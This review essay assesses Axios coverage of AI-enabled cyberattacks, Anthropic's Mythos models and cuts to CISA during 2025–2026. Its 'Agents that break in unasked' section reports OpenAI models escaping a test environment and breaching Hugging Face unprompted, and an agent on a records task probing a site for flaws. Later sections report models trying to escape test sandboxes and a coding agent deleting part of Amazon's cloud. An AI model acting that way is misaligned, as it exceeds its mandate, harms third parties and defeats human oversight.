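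Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits, and with that much searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The Axios comparison of Mythos with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, has the same problem. Axios reported roughly 500 zero-days found by Opus 4.6 and a much larger output from Mythos, but didn't report how much searching each model had done.

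Mythos Preview did worst on curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, where it found one low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier AI tools. But he and the internet company Cloudflare noticed that it raised few false alarms, which is useful because people have to check every report.

The review therefore supports Sabin's early users on the main point. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers but said it hadn't found any entirely new classes of vulnerability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, similarly called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The April 21 edition understated the model's abilities when it reported that it wasn't "radically more capable"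 than earlier ones. Mythos Preview could often write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, which older models could rarely do.

### Who can afford to defend?

The organizations that most need help with security often have the hardest time getting it. Axios wrote on April 14 that Mythos could bring major security advances to water systems and gas suppliers with few resources, though a week later even CISA had no access. The Information reported on June 2 that 150 more organizations would get the model, and in October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

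Price is a second barrier. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and according to the April 21 edition, the AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens in some of its tests. After the free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, so a run of that size would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A spy agency could afford this routinely even though a small company couldn't, so cost offers less protection against serious attackers than Axios implied in its "Yes, but."

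The June 30 edition offered advice for companies without Mythos, under the headline "You don't need Mythos to prepare for Mythos." Phil Venables, the investor whose forecast of automated attacks Sabin had reported in 2025, told Axios that companies could find plenty of vulnerabilities with cheaper models they already had. The edition also cited Verizon's finding that only about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited vulnerability, which supports the experts' advice to spend on basics such as access controls.

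Axios went further and claimed that a range of tools already rivaled the best models at both finding and exploiting zero-days. Its evidence was that Aisle, a security company, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one. That comparison covers only finding flaws, in a single program, and Axios didn't report how long either search took or how much it cost. Epoch AI's results suggest that Mythos had its clearest lead in exploiting flaws.

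In July, Microsoft and Google joined Cisco in offering small models for security tasks. John Flynn, a security executive at Google DeepMind, told Axios that many defenders either couldn't get into the programs for frontier models or found that "the token cost is insane." Small models could plausibly help, but the story contains no test results, and both executives it quotes were launching the products. Test results matter because they can show how much a tool misses. Sabin's newsletter reported that in a 2025 trial on nearly 4,000 files, Project Ire, an earlier Microsoft agent that detects malware, was right about nearly nine in ten of the files it flagged but caught only about a quarter of the malicious ones.

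Cheap AI has also created more work for defenders. On March 10, 2026, Axios reported that volunteers who maintain open-source software were overwhelmed by AI-written reports of supposed flaws. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now received hundreds at once. Each report could take a volunteer two to eight hours.

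Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. He ended his cash rewards program and, after a month's break, began accepting reports again without paying for them. Axios warned that better models could make the flood worse. Such models will produce more reports, but Stenberg's complaint was about bad ones, and Mythos Preview's low false alarm rate suggests that quality may improve. The problem for volunteers would then be fixing all the genuine flaws.

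### Agents that break in unasked

In February 2026 Axios wrote, "The autonomous world is here. No one is ready," about Moltbook, a social network where 1.5 million AI agents had signed up in a few days. In its "Reality check," Axios said that people had created the agents and were still directing them, and it reported further down that only about 17,000 people were behind all 1.5 million. The site had serious security holes, but it was poor evidence of agents acting independently.

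In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The breach was much closer to fully autonomous than the Claude espionage campaign of 2025.

The July 28 edition called the breach "the warning shot defenders have been afraid was coming." Citing other outlets, it reported that OpenAI hadn't noticed a "dayslong hacking spree" until after somebody notified the FBI, and that the attack took hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. Both durations could be right if the break-in was only one part of the spree, but Axios didn't explain the difference. OpenAI had not yet published its technical account.

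Axios reported that the researchers had turned off the models' safety guardrails. Customers would get a product with those guardrails on, so the test is a better guide to the models' capability, which they had either way, than to how that product would behave. Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, the test was also a fair preview of what a criminal might one day run, which the newsletter's sources expected to happen within months.

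On October 3, Sabin (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that OpenAI had warned over 100 organizations that its agents might have gained access to their systems while the company was testing models before release. Researchers at Transluce, which studies AI behavior, and the security start-up Corridor had also found agents targeting government websites in the United States and Canada. Jack Cable, Corridor's co-founder, told her that the hacks he had seen were "quite limited, quite rudimentary."

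Sabin put that judgement under "Reality check", where she added that in many of the newly reported cases the agents had been accessing publicly available databases and websites. The figure of 100 organizations is therefore an upper limit, and it covers a looser category than break-ins. She also cited "tens of thousands" of cases under investigation, a number from her colleague's scoop (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Investigators hadn't finished sorting those cases, so they can't be counted as successful hacks either.

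The more worrying finding was that an agent assigned to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s began testing the site for vulnerabilities when it ran into obstacles, although its task had nothing to do with security. "The fact that it was happening at all is quite concerning," Cable said. His company sells AI security tools, and Axios had covered its funding in an exclusive the year before. His view still carries some extra weight because he was playing down the sophistication of the attacks.

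Sabin concluded that companies should defend themselves much as before, by closing exposed services, replacing leaked passwords and patching known flaws. That is sound advice for the rudimentary cases, but the Hugging Face breach was a multistep attack on a technology company, and Sabin didn't discuss in the October story whether these measures would have stopped it.

### Tests that can't keep up

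Two weeks before that breach became news, David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025 he considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless."

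That claim was too broad by the time Axios printed it in July 2026. Epoch AI agreed that older tests such as CyberGym could measure little further progress, but newer ones showed clear differences between the leading models. On one that requires complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. The same edition of the newsletter described several new benchmarks of this kind, including one from Irregular, a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

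Slater wanted tests to cover longer attacks, measure what those attacks cost and use settings that resemble a company's real systems. Such tests are expensive and harder to contain. He told Axios that models were already trying to escape their isolated test environments, and the Hugging Face breach soon showed what could happen when they succeeded.

Outside testers are poorly placed to take this on. Some told Axios in July that they now had days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, so they hit its usage limits before finishing a thorough evaluation. They also said large benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build. The newsletter's summary named only one of these testers, Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR. It also didn't identify the AI companies that had cut testing time, so readers couldn't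 tell whether some had cut it more than others.

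## What has Sabin reported about how Washington is preparing?

In most stories about Washington, Sabin argues that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper while the government cuts CISA, the agency that helps Americans defend against them. CISA protects civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power grids, water systems and banks.

In April 2023, during the Biden administration, Sabin reported from a San Francisco security conference that Washington had created at least three senior cyber posts while CISA kept growing, and that executives no longer knew whom to call in a major incident. AI was a side subject, and researchers there told her they were already tired of the hype about ChatGPT. Eric Goldstein, a CISA official, said the government probably heard about only a quarter of cyber incidents. The plan for reporting AI security threats that led *Codebook* in January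 2025 came only days before Biden left office.

### An agency a third smaller

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, at first mostly through buyouts and early retirements. In October, Axios reported that its parent department was laying off another 176 people, many and perhaps all of them at CISA. If all of them worked there, they made up 7% of the agency, which implies a workforce of about 2,500. President Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs and $707 million.

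The agency also had no confirmed director. Axios reported that Congress left for the holidays in December without voting on Trump's nominee, Sean Plankey, and cited a Politico story that the acting director had failed a polygraph test. The Department of Homeland Security told Axios that the test was "unsanctioned" and that staff had misled CISA's leaders about it. Plankey withdrew in April 2026.

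Joshi (2025), of the World Economic Forum, noted that companies had meanwhile lost legal protection for sharing threat information with the government when the law providing it expired on October 1, 2025. Three weeks later, industry sources told Axios that CISA's threat-sharing system had gone silent during a major attack by a foreign state. Their account is the closest the coverage comes to showing that the staff cuts did harm, but the federal government was also shut down that month, so the cuts were only one possible cause.

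Axios connected these developments to AI on November 16, 2025, in its story about Anthropic's espionage report. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), a May story with no visible byline, makes the argument most fully. According to that story, CISA was "at its weakest just when it's needed most" and had never replaced its chief AI officer. An unnamed industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game." Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said it lacked "the bench strength" to advise the White House on how threats were changing.

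The story also includes counterevidence that CISA was planning to hire more than 300 people and that a draft executive order gave it a coordinating role in handling vulnerabilities. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, which would weaken the whole argument, but Axios gave their doubts one sentence and didn't name any of the experts.

Sabin's reporting shows that CISA has fewer people and less influence, but it is weaker evidence that federal cyber defense as a whole is shrinking, because some of the money and authority went elsewhere. The White House gave its national cyber director more say over policy. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to the April 28 edition of Axios. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, told Sabin that he wanted to be able to run any model, even a Chinese one,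 but always with human oversight. These changes do little for water utilities that used to call CISA for advice.

### The administration's account

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has described the government's approach mainly as building in security without writing new rules. Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) quoted him in February saying that the internet's builders had left security out and that he wanted to avoid doing the same with AI. Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, after abruptly canceling a signing in May.

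Cairncross defended the order at Black Hat in August. He said regulation would "strangle" innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He wanted a flexible system through which companies and the government could share information and respond to breaches. Nick Andersen, then CISA's acting director, cited Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI, as an example.

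In September, Cairncross said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In his view, AI has exposed old problems rather than created new ones, and he blamed the old problems on decades of "under-resourcing and deprioritization" of basic security.

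That diagnosis is close to what Sabin's sources say about familiar attacks getting faster. The dispute is over the remedy. Cairncross's case for a voluntary system has a gap, because such a system needs people in government whom companies know and trust, and an industry source told Axios in May that CISA's partners no longer knew whom to share intelligence with.

### Who in government could use Mythos?

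Anthropic publicly named only 12 of the organizations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell which agencies had it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 16, 2026), to which Sabin contributed, described talks about access for civilian departments such as Energy and Treasury.

Three days later, Curi and Sabin reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the National Security Agency already had the model. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while one of its own agencies was using the newest one.

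Two sources confirmed that the NSA was using Mythos, but only one said that the model was spreading more widely in the department. Axios still stated as fact, near the top of the story, that the military was "broadening its use" of Anthropic's tools. The reporters couldn't establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Reuters relayed the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

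On April 21, Sabin reported, again citing two sources, that CISA did not have access to Mythos. Anthropic had previously said only that it had briefed the agency. The lack of access mattered because banks and utilities often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. Sabin wrote that it was unclear whether the turmoil at CISA was part of the reason. The May story left out that caveat and listed the lack of access as one sign of the agency's decline.

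Defense One (2026) credited the Axios report when it covered CISA's access to Mythos in June. By early July the agency was using the model to scan government code for bugs, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Together, the two scoops revealed that intelligence officials had the model before civilian defenders did, which neither Anthropic nor the agencies had disclosed. The gap lasted about two months.

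### A hearing and a quarrel over China

Anthropic's espionage report also led to a hearing before two House Homeland Security subcommittees on December 17, 2025. The day before, Axios previewed the testimony of Anthropic's Logan Graham, which it had received first. Graham called the campaign "the first indicator" of attacks on an unprecedented scale and urged lawmakers to keep advanced AI chips away from adversaries. Axios didn't mention Anthropic's own interest in such controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

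The newsletter's next edition covered the hearing in one sentence, which said it had focused on how lawmakers should intervene, "if at all." The two editions reported one witness's prepared case but not how members of Congress responded to it.

By the June 23, 2026, edition, the argument was about China. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. A new open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had recently impressed Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. The administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after using export controls to bar foreigners from them.

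Axios quoted people with differing views. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, thought China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting each other off. Sacks's figure has held up fairly well for hacking, since Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

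In the same edition, Axios asked why OpenAI had been able to update its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without similar resistance. This was a good question, and neither OpenAI nor the White House replied. But Axios supported the comparison with results from CyberGym, a public test it wrongly called "internal", on which GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A gap that small on an aging benchmark is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. Anthropic's two models returned on July 1.

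### Seven experts on "the big one"

For the February 24, 2026, edition, the seven experts whom Axios asked to picture a major AI-enabled attack gave quite different answers.

| Expert | Background | Scenario or worry |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Panetta | Former defense secretary | An attack like "several nuclear bombs" that paralyzes a country and disables its backup systems |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command | A group with a weaker model loses control of its agents, which hit water or food supplies |
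| Jen Easterly | Former CISA director | A "quiet evolution of familiar tactics", with attackers feeding bad data to autonomous systems |
| Chris Inglis | First national cyber director | AI makes leaders overconfident and readier to act |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Former Pentagon cyber policy chief | Criminals have a model pick out vulnerable hospitals and take them offline |
| Kevin Mandia | Founder of the security firm Mandiant | A strike on one industry or a few targets, such as a city's power supply |
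| Michael Hayden | Former CIA director | An attack of unprecedented scale within perhaps one to five years, possibly by Russia |

Several of them pointed to water and electricity. They also tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate strike, partly because governments know the risks of attacking the United States directly.

The edition also printed 14 predictions from readers, 12 of whom worked for security vendors. Some of these predictions were closely related to what the vendors sell. For example, Dashlane, which makes a password manager, expected attackers to get in through leaked credentials.

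Two days later, Axios published the experts' recommendations. Panetta wanted better intelligence on AI attacks. Nakasone called for organizations to improve their defenses continuously instead of scrambling after each incident, and Sulmeyer wanted them to stop treating security as a problem for the IT department.

They disagreed most sharply over the role of humans. Mandia expected AI agents to do most of the attacking and defending within five years, with few humans involved. Inglis warned against no longer having humans review what agents do, because defenders need to know who made a decision and why. Sabin supported Inglis's point with a Financial Times report that a coding agent had taken part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to delete and rebuild it.

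A collection like this can show where experienced people see weak points. When former officials with different careers all worry about utilities, that is a reason to inspect them. But the answers don't indicate how likely an attack is, because the officials were asked to assume one was coming and none of them gave odds. Panetta was also describing what AI's capabilities "could be" rather than anything he had seen.

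The follow-up made the problem worse by saying that the experts "agree on one thing: A major AI-enabled cyberattack is coming." But the first edition had described Hayden as more definitive about this than the others, and Easterly had said that a dramatic new kind of attack was unlikely. The follow-up did add that Mandia was starting an AI security company, which the first edition had left out. In April, Mandia told reporters that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from cutting off power, which makes his February scenario look less likely.

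The best evidence in the February 24 edition was a one-line item near the end about Amazon's discovery that a Russian-speaking group had used AI in successful attacks on more than 600 network security devices. Easterly's forecast of familiar tactics has held up best since then. Nakasone was partly right about lost control, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI companies.

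### States, towns and elections

Cuts in Washington matter most to places that can't replace the help they lose. Randy Rose of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security told Axios for the May 19, 2026, edition that some school districts and rural towns have no security staff, and that the person in charge of IT may be the school nurse or "the town clerk's grandson". These places could struggle even with a tool like Mythos, because someone still has to fix the flaws it finds.

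In a survey by Deloitte and the association of state chief information officers, 47% of state security chiefs weren't confident that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks, and 63% weren't confident that their state could secure the data of its agencies and public universities. The questions differ, but the answers suggest that many states had a basic security problem before AI made it more urgent.

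The edition is less clear about what states wanted. It reported that security officials from more than a dozen states had written to AI companies, "urgently seeking" a place in their testing projects, but it also said under "Reality check" that state and local bodies weren't rushing to get the models. Both could be true if the letter came from the better-staffed states. Congress was considering whether to renew a grant program that had provided $1 billion for state and local security.

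Elections are the clearest case of lost federal help. Axios reported on November 4, 2025, that CISA had laid off its election staff, including the field workers who inspected local systems. A center that sent election offices real-time threat alerts had lost its federal funding. Brianna Lennon, a county clerk in Missouri, said, "I'm not a cybersecurity expert," and missed being able to consult one. Pamela Smith of the nonprofit Verified Voting thought elections would stay secure anyway but expected smaller offices to struggle with the cost. The story doesn't mention AI.

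A year later, the newsletter added AI to the argument. Its lead story on November 3, 2026, "States secure vote after federal pullback", reported that states had largely taken over election security after nearly two years of federal cuts, just as AI threatened to make attacks easier.

Other outlets also reported this retreat. Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026) reported that CISA published its midterm plan only 40 days before the vote, after election officials had already turned elsewhere for help. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) described weaker cooperation between federal officials and their state and industry partners just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

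Voting then went mostly smoothly, News From The States' *Voters sail through a mostly smooth Election Day* (2026) reported that evening. This is good news for the states' preparations, but it doesn't show whether anyone tried to attack or how the states would have coped with an attack. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expected them to investigate the cuts to CISA aggressively.
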